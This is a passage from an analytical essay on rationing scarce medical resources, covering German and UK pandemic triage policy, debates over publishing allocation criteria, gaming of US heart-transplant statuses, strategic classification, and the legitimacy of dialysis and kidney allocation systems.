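Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the law. In an order of 23 September 2025, published that November, the court declared section 5c void. It agreed that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and found that the federal parliament lacked the power to impose such a restriction. Parliament's power over infectious disease covers fighting a pandemic, but the court regarded triage as a way of coping with a pandemic's consequences. Two of the eight judges dissented.

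The doctors won because parliament lacked the power to pass the restrictions, so the court did not decide whether parliament's criteria were acceptable. It also rejected the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions. A state could therefore pass the same restrictions, including the ban on withdrawal, and their substance could then be challenged in court.

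The sixteen states had not legislated by the spring of 2026. In *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, Wahlen (2025), a Green member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city's government for its plans and a timetable. The government replied in December 2025 that the states were discussing a joint approach and that all sixteen should have the same rules, but it gave no timetable. In April 2026 the German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) was still calling for legislation in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. Until the states act, Germany is close to where it was before 2021, with a constitutional duty to protect disabled patients and no statute that fulfils it.

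The council wants to do more than replace section 5c. It would have doctors ask whether each patient has a real chance of surviving intensive care, and would forbid them to compare the chances of those who do. This is closer to Taurek's position than to any of the American plans. In the earlier example, patients with chances of 80% and 20% would count as equals, and a hospital that chose among the three by lottery would save half as many lives as one that chose the patient with the best chance. The council argues that comparisons leave room for prejudice about disability. That concern is reasonable when the chances are close, given how poorly SOFA performed, but when the gap is as wide as 80 to 20, ignoring it would lead to many more deaths.

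### The British tool that was never issued

Britain started writing a national triage tool but stopped. On 20 March 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance, published a flowchart for decisions about critical care. It used a frailty scale meant for people over 65. A physically healthy younger person with a learning disability can score as frail on this scale because they need help with daily tasks. Representatives of people with learning disabilities threatened legal action, and NICE amended the flowchart within 48 hours.

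The health department set up a separate group of three on 21 March to plan for a complete shortage of intensive care. Its members were a law professor, a professor of general practice and the intensive-care doctor Ganesh Suntharalingam, who later co-wrote the expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Under their draft, hospitals would make decisions as usual as long as a bed was available anywhere they could reach. They would start ranking patients only after a national declaration, giving priority to those most likely to survive and benefit. The group's brief excluded withdrawing ventilators and turning people away to keep beds free.

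To help with the ranking, clinicians drafted a decision aid that considered age, frailty and other illnesses. An early version gave patients points for age, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Top NHS medic*. After consulting the department's ethics advisers and groups for older and disabled people, the working group replaced the numerical score with written criteria. It also changed the frailty assessment to avoid disadvantaging people with stable disabilities.

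On 28 March, a week after the group started, the department told its chair that it no longer expected to run out of critical care and would issue no guidance. Somebody leaked the early version with the scores still in it, which misled the public about the final state of the work. According to the expert report, the leak did not influence the decision. Suntharalingam has an interest in that account, but The Independent reported that Stephen Powis, NHS England's medical director, also told the Inquiry that officials dropped the document as the peak approached.

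The Intensive Care Society, a professional body, published the finished framework in April 2020, but it had no official standing. Several medical organisations endorsed it, while others, including the doctors' regulator, declined. NICE had already faced a legal threat over guidance that treated disabled people badly. Disability advocates had since gone to court over the government's failure to publish any guidance, fearing that doctors would discriminate without it, but they lost.

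Official policy throughout the pandemic was to admit patients to intensive care on the usual clinical grounds and to transfer them if a unit was full. Heather Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, found that this did not always happen and said that some patients could not get into intensive care (The Irish Times, *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds*, 2026). According to the expert report, exhausted staff probably applied stricter thresholds, knowingly or not. If a doctor therefore refused a patient they would normally have admitted, the loss came from an execution error, because the official policy had not changed. The patient's family would have found this almost impossible to prove, because there was no written threshold to compare the decision against.

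The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* (19 March 2026) recommends a published triage framework for the whole UK, which the government had decided not to issue. It calls for public involvement, clear triggers for the framework's use and a statement of doctors' legal duties, but leaves the criteria to whoever writes the framework. The four governments had six months to publish a plan and timetable, and by August the Inquiry had received no response.

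## Should the people affected be told the criteria?

In 2020, British patients could not read the rule that would have decided who got intensive care if there wasn't enough, because the government never issued its draft. Some writers think patients are often better off not knowing such rules. They accept that someone must choose who gets a ventilator or a liver, but doubt that announcing the criteria does much good. Their opponents defend publicity, the requirement that criteria and the reasons for them be open to the people they affect. A hidden criterion is a factor that affects who receives the good without the people affected knowing about it.

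### Choices that offend a society's values

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American law professors Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt separate the decision about how much of a scarce good to produce from the decision about who gets it. The first can pass for ordinary budgeting. The second is harder to accept because most societies profess that life is beyond price and that every life matters equally, and almost any criterion for choosing among dying patients seems to contradict one of these beliefs. If a published rule puts Ben ahead of Ana because he is 34, every older person can infer that their remaining years count for less.

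Calabresi and Bobbitt worry that announcing the criteria weakens people's belief that their society regards lives as equal. If parliament votes that people like Ana should die first, no more people die than if a doctor quietly lets her die, but citizens lose some of their reason to hold that belief. The belief restrains people in many other situations, so weakening it could do more damage than choosing patients somewhat less well.

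*Fair allocation systems* (2022) lists the four ways of allocating described in Calabresi and Bobbitt's book: markets, politically accountable systems, lotteries and custom. Custom is more an attitude that informs the other three. Calabresi and Bobbitt are also interested in juries, which give a verdict without reasons and so spare the public a general statement about whose life is worth more. Every method offends some value. Markets favour the rich, lotteries ignore need, and juries can be arbitrary. Societies therefore tend to switch methods once the faults of the current one become too visible.

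This defence of secrecy is weaker than it first looks. Calabresi and Bobbitt count honesty among the values at stake, and people who discover a hidden criterion can object to the deception as well as the criterion. In *Governing the allocation of scarce resources*, Chinitz (2014) recalls the book *The Painful Prescription*, which described how British doctors subtly denied dialysis to patients over 65. Learning this gave readers as much reason to doubt that Britain valued old people's lives as an official age limit would have.

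### Leaving the choice to doctors

The American sociologist David Mechanic defended this kind of unwritten practice, called implicit rationing, in *Dilemmas in Rationing Health Care Services* (1995). Doctors work within a fixed budget and decide patient by patient who gets what care. Mechanic accepts explicit limits on spending and on unproven technology, but thinks written rules work badly for decisions about individual patients.

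One reason is that rules fit people poorly. British kidney doctors favoured younger patients for dialysis, but they could still treat a fit 75-year-old, and over time they treated a larger share of older people. Rules also ignore how much patients want a treatment. Some who care little about it receive it, while others who care a great deal are refused and campaign through the press, and officials often give way. Some British health districts that refused to pay for fertility treatment later relaxed the ban. Waiting lists also ration care, but Mechanic finds that they cause less conflict than a flat refusal.

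Mechanic concedes that discretion rewards insistent, well-informed patients and gives doctors' prejudices more influence. A respected British kidney specialist, for example, thought that having a job was a proper criterion for dialysis. That resembles the graduate rule, except that only the doctor knew about it, so no patient could challenge it. Instability is also not always a fault. Disability groups destabilised American triage plans by attacking them in 2020, but the states dropped criteria that were hard to defend.

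Mechanic also doubts that explicit rules bind powerful people. In 1961, a committee that included community members chose dialysis patients at the University of Washington. Mechanic was having lunch there with the head of the unit when word came that a senator wanted a friend treated. The doctors immediately planned to admit the friend as a research subject. The committee's procedure didn't stop them, but it meant they needed a pretext, and anyone who knew the procedure could have recognised the favour as a breach. Without the procedure, the favour would have looked like ordinary clinical judgement.

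All of this supports hidden discretion better than it supports a hidden formula. A doctor can notice that a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern, but a secret formula is as rigid as a published one, and patients can't find out where it fits them badly. Sarah Meredith faced something close to this with the UK liver score, which her doctors could not explain or override.

The health economist Joanna Coast argued in the *BMJ* in 1997 that openness can itself hurt people. *Possible disutility associated with explicit health care rationing* (Coast, 2011) discusses two harms. Patients suffer "deprivation disutility" when they learn that a treatment could help them but is too scarce for them to get it. Citizens suffer "denial disutility" when they have to take part in refusing care to others. A dying man who believes that his doctors did everything possible may be calmer than one who knows he missed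 the cutoff for treatment by three points.

Interviews with patients give this some support. Owen-Smith, Coast and Donovan (2010), in *The desirability of being open about health care rationing decisions*, interviewed 31 patients and 21 professionals about severe obesity and breast cancer care. Nearly all the patients wanted to know how money affected their care, but knowing could be distressing, and one patient regretted it. The professionals believed in openness but often rationed without saying so. Another interview study, *I can see where they're coming from*, found that patients' general views about the need for rationing differed sharply from their reactions when a shortage affected their own treatment.

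Studies this small can't establish how common the distress is, but they do suggest that hospitals should offer the information and let patients decline it. Hospitals also have to weigh the distress against what a patient can do with the information, such as look for a living donor.

### Rules that work only in secret

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended secrecy more generally. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that, for a utilitarian, an act that would be wrong if done openly can be right if done in secret, because openness may lead others to copy it with worse results. He added that utilitarians should keep this view itself fairly secret.

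Suppose a transplant body holds back one liver in fifty for patients whom its formula clearly misjudges. If few people know about the reserve, the livers can go to the patients it was meant for. Once the body announces it, every hospital will claim that its own patients qualify, and the reserve will become a second waiting list. In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's reasoning that if only consequences make acts right or wrong, and publicity changes the consequences, then some acts will be right only while they stay secret.

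In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams rejected this kind of secrecy, which he called "Government House utilitarianism" after the residences of British colonial governors. An elite knows the real justification for the rules, and everyone else follows them without knowing it. Williams thought that a decent society should not depend on its members misunderstanding how its institutions work. A utilitarian could answer that the comparison is unfair, since colonial governors didn't count their subjects' interests equally and a good transplant body would. But patients who don't know about the reserve can't check whether the body counts their interests equally or gives the spare livers to its members' friends.

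John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, and they assume that everyone will know the principles they choose. They therefore can't pick one that works only if most people are ignorant of it. A consequentialist may object that this assumes the conclusion, but Rawls argues that people are more likely to support an arrangement over a lifetime, even when they lose by it, if they can see that it treats them with respect. He was writing about a society's basic institutions, so the condition covers the aim of a liver allocation policy much more clearly than the sodium coefficient in its scoring formula.

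Some lawyers have proposed telling officials and the public different things. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), Meir Dan-Cohen imagines the two groups in separate soundproof rooms, where the public hears rules about how to behave and officials hear rules about how to judge. The public could then hear a rule to resist criminals' threats, while judges privately excused people who had given in to a terrible one. If people knew about the excuse, some might give in too soon or pretend to have been threatened.

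This works less well for a scarce good. A judge can show mercy to one defendant without convicting another, but every secret exception on a waiting list moves somebody else down. That person still believes in the public rule and never learns that they lost the liver because of a different one. The soundproof rooms also have a practical flaw in transplantation, because the doctors who need to know the rules also supply the facts about patients.

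### What outsiders can check

In the 1997 *BMJ* debate, the philosopher Len Doyal argued for explicit criteria. OHE's *Our Certain Fate* summarises the case that such criteria are essential for "the moral management of health care", and that keeping them from patients may make doctors' lives easier without serving patients or taxpayers. A patient who doesn't know why a hospital refused treatment can hardly argue that the refusal was wrong.

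Norman Daniels and James Sabin turned this demand into a procedure, which they call accountability for reasonableness. Their *Limits to Health Care* (1997) starts from the observation that people disagree about how to ration and are likely to go on disagreeing. They therefore ask whether the body in charge meets four conditions:

1. Publicity: the decisions and the reasons for them are open to everyone.
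2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet health needs with limited resources.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the body can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

The graduate rule fails Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition. The UK liver score did poorly on appeals, since Meredith had none. Carla and Dev are a harder case. Urgency, survival and distance are all relevant reasons, so a board could meet all four conditions whether it gave distance a weight of 10 or 15. We can use the conditions to judge whether people had a fair hearing before the board chose, but not to decide whether Carla or Dev should get the lungs.

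Making the criteria public also has a use that doesn't depend on any theory of justice. A written aim that predates the decision helps people tell an intended loss from an error, but only if they can read it. If the aim is secret, Ben's family can't compare it with the record of who got livers, even if that record is complete.

A confidential auditor could also make the comparison, so keeping the criteria from the public doesn't rule out every check. But outsiders would then have to trust the auditor's judgement and honesty. Members of a patient group were the first to object to the liver score's five-year cap, and they could do so because they had some idea of how the score worked.

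### Heart pumps after 2018

Officials often have a more practical reason for hiding criteria, which is to prevent gaming. People who know what earns priority may produce it artificially. The American rules for donor hearts were an unusually good test of this worry.

Until October 2018, the US system sorted adults waiting for a heart into three levels of urgency. Too many patients reached the top levels, and their risks of dying varied widely. The OPTN replaced the three levels with six, called statuses, and tied most of the upper ones to the device or drug supporting the patient. A stronger treatment presumably meant a sicker patient. Someone in cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood, could qualify for status 2 if treated with an intra-aortic balloon pump. Doctors thread this device through an artery into the aorta, where it inflates and deflates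 to help the heart.

In 2016, commenters warned the OPTN that hospitals would use the pumps to raise patients' priority, since pumps are easier to insert than other devices (Carmack, 2023, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*). The heart committee tightened the conditions but left pumps in status 2, because patients with pumps were then dying about as often as others in that group. Those deaths had occurred under the old rules, so they couldn't show how sick the typical pump patient would be under the new ones.

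Before the change, 13% of heart patients had a balloon pump at the time of transplant. Afterwards nearly 40% did. The OPTN's own monitoring found that pump patients in status 2 now died on the list at a rate closer to that of status 3. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival amongst non-extracorporeal membrane oxygenation high-urgency heart* compares urgent patients from the two periods, leaving out those on the most intensive form of life support:

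| | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| On a balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| Time on the waiting list | 71 days | 19 days |
| Waiting-list mortality | 19% | 7% |
| Alive three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

The new rules, and not just a change in medical opinion, seem to have led doctors to use more pumps. Messick (2025), in *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device*, describes a 2020 study by Anubodh Varshney and colleagues. It found that in the year after the new rules, temporary devices became more common among shock patients in hospitals with transplant programmes, but not in other cardiac intensive-care units. A general change in medical opinion should have affected both. There is also evidence from patients with certain rarer heart diseases. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic* reports that most of them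 joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in status 2 by the time of their transplant. They appear to have reached status 2 through balloon pumps, although the OPTN had created special exceptions for them.

The number of unnecessary pumps is less certain. The OPTN reviewed 2,206 status 2 registrations that relied on a balloon pump to see whether doctors had first tried inotropes, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. In one set of records 83% showed no such attempt, and in another 65%. But the old rule didn't require an attempt, so some doctors may have tried the drugs without recording it, and others may have had a good reason to go straight to the pump. The figures show how many patients would have failed a new test, which is probably more than the number whose doctors were gaming the old rule.

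The fall in mortality doesn't prove that the gaming was harmless. Suppose 19 of 100 urgent patients die waiting, and doctors then use pumps to move 100 healthier patients into the urgent group, 2 of whom would have died anyway. Mortality in the group falls from 19% to 10.5% without anyone living longer. Some of the improvement was probably real, since faster transplants save people who would have died waiting. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing Heart* also found that deaths among the most urgent patients, those in status 1, fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years, and a balloon pump alone doesn't put anyone in that group.

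The new rules lowered the priority of patients with a durable left ventricular assist device (LVAD), a pump that surgeons implant for long-term use and that many patients live with at home. Stable LVAD patients went from the second-highest priority to status 4. According to a study that Messick quotes, the share who went on to a transplant fell from 35% to 18.6%. Much of this loss was intended, because stable LVAD patients die at a rate of only about 2 per 100 patient-years and the OPTN wanted hearts to go to people in greater danger. But an LVAD patient who lost a heart to someone no sicker, whose doctor had inserted a balloon pump to gain status, was harmed by a specification error. Nobody had broken the rule, since the balloon pump was really there and the forms were accurate. The error was that the OPTN measured urgency by treatment, which doctors choose.

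In December 2023 the board approved a new test to fix the problem, set out in OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023). For a patient with a balloon pump to get status 2, doctors must normally show that inotropes at specified doses failed to stabilise the patient. They don't have to show this if the patient is in an immediate emergency or develops a dangerous heart rhythm on the drugs. To keep the patient at status 2 beyond 14 days, the hospital must show that it tried and failed to take the patient off the pump. The federal budget office had not approved the change by the end of April 2025, and OPTN (2025) gives a start date of 17 September that year, more than 21 months after the vote.

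A stricter test may lead hospitals to seek more exceptions, which they can request from a review board when a patient doesn't fit the criteria. *The New Heart Allocation Policy Has Increased Listing by Exception* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) found that transplants by exception had risen significantly since 2018, although the new statuses were partly meant to make exceptions rarer. At a meeting in September 2025, committee members pointed out that some patients who fail the new test may need an exception even to reach status 3 (OPTN, 2025).

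The OPTN also decided to give LVAD patients more priority the longer they have been on the device. Under the policy, a stable patient moves up to status 3 after six years and status 2 after eight (Ahn, Attia and colleagues, 2026, *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy for Adult Heart Transplant*). A second phase would shorten these periods to five and seven years. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* records that many patients and hospitals thought even the shorter periods too long. Their complaint has some force, since about 36% of patients with the current type of LVAD die within five years.

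None of this gives the OPTN much reason to hide its criteria from patients. Doctors inserted the pumps, and they have to know the criteria because they fill in the forms. Making the criteria public also led to the warning in 2016, two years before the problem began, but the committee made the mistake of acting on only part of it.

### Which criteria are safe to publish?

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. In the basic model, from a 2016 paper of that title by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and two colleagues, a designer first publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features. A person whose true features are *x* can then present different ones, *x′*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, so the person chooses *x′* to maximise

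*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Nobody puts more into changing their features than acceptance is worth to them. The designer knows this and looks for a rule that, after everyone has adjusted, makes the decisions their true features would justify.

Suppose a heart patient's urgency runs from 0 to 100 and the designers want to give top status to everyone at 60 or above. A doctor gains *B* when a patient gets top status and loses *k* for each false point of urgency added, so the doctor will add up to *B*/*k* points. If *B* is 10 and *k* is 0.5, doctors will add up to 20 points, and every patient whose true urgency is at least 40 can get top status. If *k* is 5, they will add at most 2 points, and the published cutoff will work almost as intended.

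When faking is easy, the designers could instead raise the cutoff to 80. Patients with a true urgency of 60 or more, the group the designers wanted, would then get in by adding up to 20 points. But sick patients would need unnecessary treatment to get what they were already entitled to, and a patient with a true urgency of 70 would lose out if their doctor refused to fake points. If faking each point is twice as hard at a second hospital, its doctors will add at most 10, so a patient there needs a true urgency of 70. Someone at 68 there would lose to someone at 61 at the first hospital. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan study this kind of unfairness in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019).

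The remedy is to choose criteria with a high *k*. A transplant body can publish the points it gives for blood type and for years since an LVAD operation without worrying about gaming, because nobody can change a patient's blood type or make the years pass faster. Carmack reports that the heart committee left some surgically implanted devices out of its new test because it judged the operations far too invasive for anyone to perform just to gain status. The committee did include other pumps that doctors insert through a blood vessel, because it expected hospitals to switch to those if they were left out.

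By this standard the inotrope test is only a partial fix. The drugs' risks add a deterrent, but a doctor still decides whether to start them. The model also assumes that one person weighs both the risk and the benefit. A patient bears the risk of an unnecessary pump, while the doctor who orders it may think mostly about getting the heart. If the doctor gives the patient's risk too little weight, the effective *k* is lower than it looks.

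Some facts are easy to lie about but also easy to check. Inspection discourages faking them, more so when the chance of being caught or the penalty is higher. This can deter doctors from falsifying records, as some did for German liver patients. It does little about the balloon pumps, because an inspector who visits the patient will find a real pump. To prevent that kind of gaming, the designers have to change what they measure.

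Keeping the criteria secret is a poor defence against gaming, since people can try to work them out from the results. A large hospital sees many more decisions than a small one, so it would probably learn a hidden criterion first and gain an advantage for its patients. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) shows that hiding a rule can make decisions less accurate than publishing it, because people act on mistaken guesses about the rule. There is a good case for hiding which files an inspector will check next month, but that information should not affect who gets a donor heart.

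### Aim, criteria, weights, code and score

A transplant body doesn't have to disclose everything or nothing, and most of the arguments apply to only part of what it could disclose.

| What the body discloses | What people could then check | Main argument for hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Whether a kind of loss was intended | Damage to shared values |
| The criteria | Whether an improper factor counts | Gaming, if faking is cheap |
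| The weights | Which criterion wins when they conflict | Gaming, and quarrels over trade-offs |
| The code | Whether the software follows the rule | Security |
| A patient's own score | Whether the facts about that patient are right | Distress |

Calabresi and Bobbitt's worry mostly concerns the aim, because stating it means openly ranking one life above another. Rawls and Williams also have their strongest case for openness here. Disclosing the aim creates little risk of gaming, since a doctor can do little with the knowledge that the body aims for the fewest deaths. Without a public aim, outsiders can't tell an intended loss from an error, so the aim is the hardest level to justify hiding.

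Whether to tell people a criterion depends largely on how hard it is to fake. If it is easy to fake and can't be checked, the allocating body should look for a better one before considering secrecy. Keeping a criterion secret would leave patients unable to object to it, and the doctors who supply the data would probably find it out anyway. The published list should also cover what each model predicts and over what period, since people could not learn of the UK liver score's five-year cap from its published inputs.

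Doctors who know the weights can work out how much a false point is worth, so publishing the weights can make gaming more precise. But the weights also decide cases like Carla's and Dev's. A body that published its criteria but not its weights could move a patient from first place to last without changing anything the public could see. Mechanic would expect endless quarrels over published weights, and the fight over distance in lung allocation supports his view. Still, the objectors in that fight had noticed a real disadvantage to the highest-priority patients, and a board ought to hear about such problems before it votes.

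Few patients will read the code, but a few outside experts could use it to find faults like the one that altered the UK liver lists for eight days in 2019. They would also need records of what the software did, because the published code may differ from the version that runs. If the body has a good security reason to withhold the code, it can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the program that makes any later substitution detectable. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes this, along with methods for proving that a decision followed the committed rule without revealing the rule. Such a proof could expose a violation of the rule, but not show whether the rule was good.

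Coast's argument about distress applies mainly to a patient's own score. A hospital can address this concern by asking patients what they want to know, as doctors already do with a prognosis. Ben might prefer not to hear that he is ninth. If he does ask, he may spot that the hospital has entered last month's blood test. But he couldn't tell from his own score whether Ana's was right, and her medical records are private, so an independent reviewer would have to compare the two files.

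## Have people accepted these systems as legitimate?

Ben's family could learn every criterion, check his score and still refuse to accept that Ana should have had the liver. Whether people accept a rule is a separate question from whether they have good reason to, and it is hard to answer. A patient who needs a liver has no second national list to join, so staying on the only one is weak evidence of approval, and the people who lose most are often dead before anyone can ask them. Donors and their families can more easily refuse to take part, which is why donation figures get so much attention after a scandal.

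### Aligning a system with a fair process

In the written version of *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and the philosopher Geoffrey Keeling propose a test of whether people have reason to accept an AI system. They would align the system with principles that result from a fair process, rather than with its designers' intentions or a general aim of being helpful, honest and harmless. They start from a duty to justify the system to the people it affects. In a society where people disagree about what matters, one group's values can't justify the system to everyone else. A fair way of choosing principles might, because people who lose under it can still see that their claims were properly considered.

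By this test, the graduate rule would be misaligned even if the software applied it faithfully, because a fair process that included non-graduates would be unlikely to put graduates first.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes two kinds of reason a patient could have for accepting a ranking she thinks is morally wrong. She might believe that the system is more likely to be right than she is, as she would with a surgeon. Or she might accept the procedure that produced the ranking, as people accept an election that their candidate lost. The first kind of reason is rarely available in allocation, because no test can settle whether urgency should outweigh years of life in the way that a biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous. Schuster and Kilov add that public input doesn't by itself make a system's decisions legitimate.

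The process can affect what people choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants. Those who didn't know their own position more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed such principles on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. But the participants had far less at stake than someone who needs a liver, and putting the worst-off first wouldn't settle the case of Ana and Ben, who disagree about which of them is worse off.

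Another question is who has to take part. *A Matter of Principle?* belongs to a wider group of proposals that *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) traces to political philosophy. One of their sources, Jürgen Habermas, distinguished reasoning done alone from argument addressed to the people affected, who can reply. Some researchers want AI systems to anticipate those replies by simulating them. Habermas wanted the actual discussion, and a transplant body can invite patients to a meeting, so it has little reason to simulate their replies.

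LaCroix (2026) raises the most practical objection in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. Misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from one side knowing more than the other, or from conflict over whose interests count. A fair process mainly addresses the last of these. People who agree on a procedure can still end up with a poor proxy for what they wanted, or with a system they can't inspect. The American lung score went through public comment and a board vote, but it still gave patients with type O blood too few points because the simulations were wrong. LaCroix also doubts that any real process is fully fair, since people with more expertise and information have more influence.

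This means patients could have equally good reasons to accept an aim and to reject the formula meant to express it. Gabriel and Keeling's proposal still stands if it is about choosing the aim.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

In Seattle in the early 1960s, a group of citizens chose which kidney patients would be treated, using almost no formula. The kidney specialist Belding Scribner had devised a tube that stayed in a patient's arm and let a machine clean the blood repeatedly. Until then, permanent kidney failure had always been fatal. According to Sanford, in *What Scribner Wrought* (2010), the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients. Those involved thought that doctors alone shouldn't choose among the suitable candidates, so the county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous volunteers: a lawyer, a minister,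 a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described the committee's work in *Life* magazine. Doctors first removed anyone who was medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and advised the committee to exclude children and people over 45. The members then restricted the programme to residents of Washington State, because state taxes had helped pay for the research. That rule eliminated the first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state. The remaining candidates had about a one in four chance of being chosen.

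To choose among them, the committee listed the factors it would consider, including age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and "future potential". The members didn't weight the factors or settle whether some of them should count for or against a candidate.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. They had two places for five candidates. A housewife from Walla Walla was at a disadvantage because her family couldn't afford to move to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best education, but in Sanford's account the banker suggested ruling them out because their families were provided for and their deaths would not burden society. The places went to an aircraft worker with six children and a businessman who was active in his church.

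It is hard to say whether the chemist's loss was intended. The committee had adopted wealth and education as criteria, but nobody had decided beforehand whether they would count for or against a candidate. Any two of the five candidates would therefore have been consistent with the list, so no outsider could have found a mistake in the decision.

The members were uneasy. The minister told Alexander he felt forced to make decisions he had no right to make, although the correct choice had seemed clear to him each time. He favoured candidates with young children. The lawyer believed in principle that candidates should be chosen by their contribution to society, but wasn't sure a great symphony would outweigh the needs of a woman with six children.

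In a 1967 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by middle-class suburban values. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". In 1965, an NBC documentary had drawn attention to the money involved. The centre expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The town of Shelton held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the sum for a young milkman, and he got his place. A war veteran who didn't want his neighbours' charity withdrew his application.

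The committee stopped selecting patients in 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations could pay for everyone suitable. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to most people with kidney failure. The law is weak evidence that the public found the committee intolerable. The Baker Institute's *Fifty Years of a National Program for the Treatment of Kidney Failure* credits the *Life* article with helping to frame the dilemma, but Rettig (1991), in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*, describes a less direct route to the law. The number of dialysis patients grew from under 1,000 in the mid-1960s to about 10,000, local papers reported on them, and the National Kidney Foundation hired a full-time lobbyist. Congressional staff had not heard of a 1967 expert report that recommended almost the same law.

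Congress answered the objections by paying for more dialysis, so that nobody had to choose between patients, rather than by replacing the committee's criteria with better ones. That was a good solution, but a liver programme can't copy it, because no budget can buy enough donor livers.

### A decade to change the kidney formula

By the early 2000s, American kidney allocation had explicit rules, but they wasted years of life. Waiting time counted so heavily that a young donor's kidney could go to someone with few years left, while a young patient received an old kidney and later needed another. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows the attempt to fix this from about 2003 onward.

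The first plan gave priority to the patients who would gain the most years of life. It used the same subtraction as the later UK liver score but without the five-year cap, so it strongly favoured the young. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), which reports a seminar by Robinson, recounts the objection of a patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. He had looked after himself and kept his kidneys working longer than expected, so under the plan he would join the list older and rank lower.

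A later plan reserved the best 20% of kidneys for the candidates likely to live longest. For the other 80%, it favoured candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. This plan would have treated older candidates better, but the federal government objected that using age so openly would violate the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

The final rule took effect in December 2014. It kept the match between the best fifth of kidneys and the fifth of candidates with the longest expected survival, but dropped the age bands. Waiting time remained the main factor for most other kidneys, but it was now counted from the start of dialysis, even if the patient had joined the list years later. Age still affects allocation through the survival estimate, which also uses diabetes, previous transplants and time on dialysis. A 65-year-old therefore has very little chance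 of reaching the top fifth. However, the survival match affects only one kidney in five, while the age bands would have affected four in five.

The OPTN estimated from simulations that the final rule would add about 8,380 years of life for each year of transplants. If the same rule had started in 2008, when the life-years plan was under discussion, the gain by the end of 2014 would have been around 50,000 years. That figure probably overstates the loss from the dispute, because no one had designed the final rule in 2008 and the objections helped to shape it. The delay in changing waiting time is harder to excuse. That change mostly helped people, many of them Black, whose doctors had referred them late, and the OPTN could have made it years earlier because it didn't depend on resolving the dispute about age.

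Robinson thinks that public participation in the long process produced more agreement and shaped opinion among the people involved. At the time of the seminar, he had read the documents and interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee. This is good evidence about those who took part, but weaker evidence about the roughly 100,000 people on the list, most of whom never attended a hearing. Robinson also found that a few minutes with an insider taught him things he hadn't learned from the long public record, which supports LaCroix's point about expertise.

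The debate also focused on age and left other losses in place. Few people paid attention to the boundaries of the local areas where organs were first offered, although waiting times could differ twentyfold between areas. Miriam Holman, a lung patient in New York, sued over such boundaries in 2017, and the OPTN then began replacing them with distances from the donor's hospital. Racial gaps also remained. *Access to Transplant for African American and Latino Patients* (2025) examined 290,763 kidney candidates under the 2014 rules. After adjustment for medical and demographic differences, the transplant rate among patients on the list was 22% lower for African American patients than for white patients, and 27% lower for Latino patients. Years of consultation about fairness hadn't produced equal access, though these figures don't identify the cause, which could lie in the ranking, in biological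 matching or in what hospitals did with the offers.

### False dialysis records in Germany

In Germany, acceptance broke down because doctors broke the rules. In the summer of 2012, newspapers reported that a surgeon at Göttingen's university hospital had falsified records to move patients up the waiting list for livers. Auditors then examined every liver transplant programme in the country and found systematic manipulation at four.

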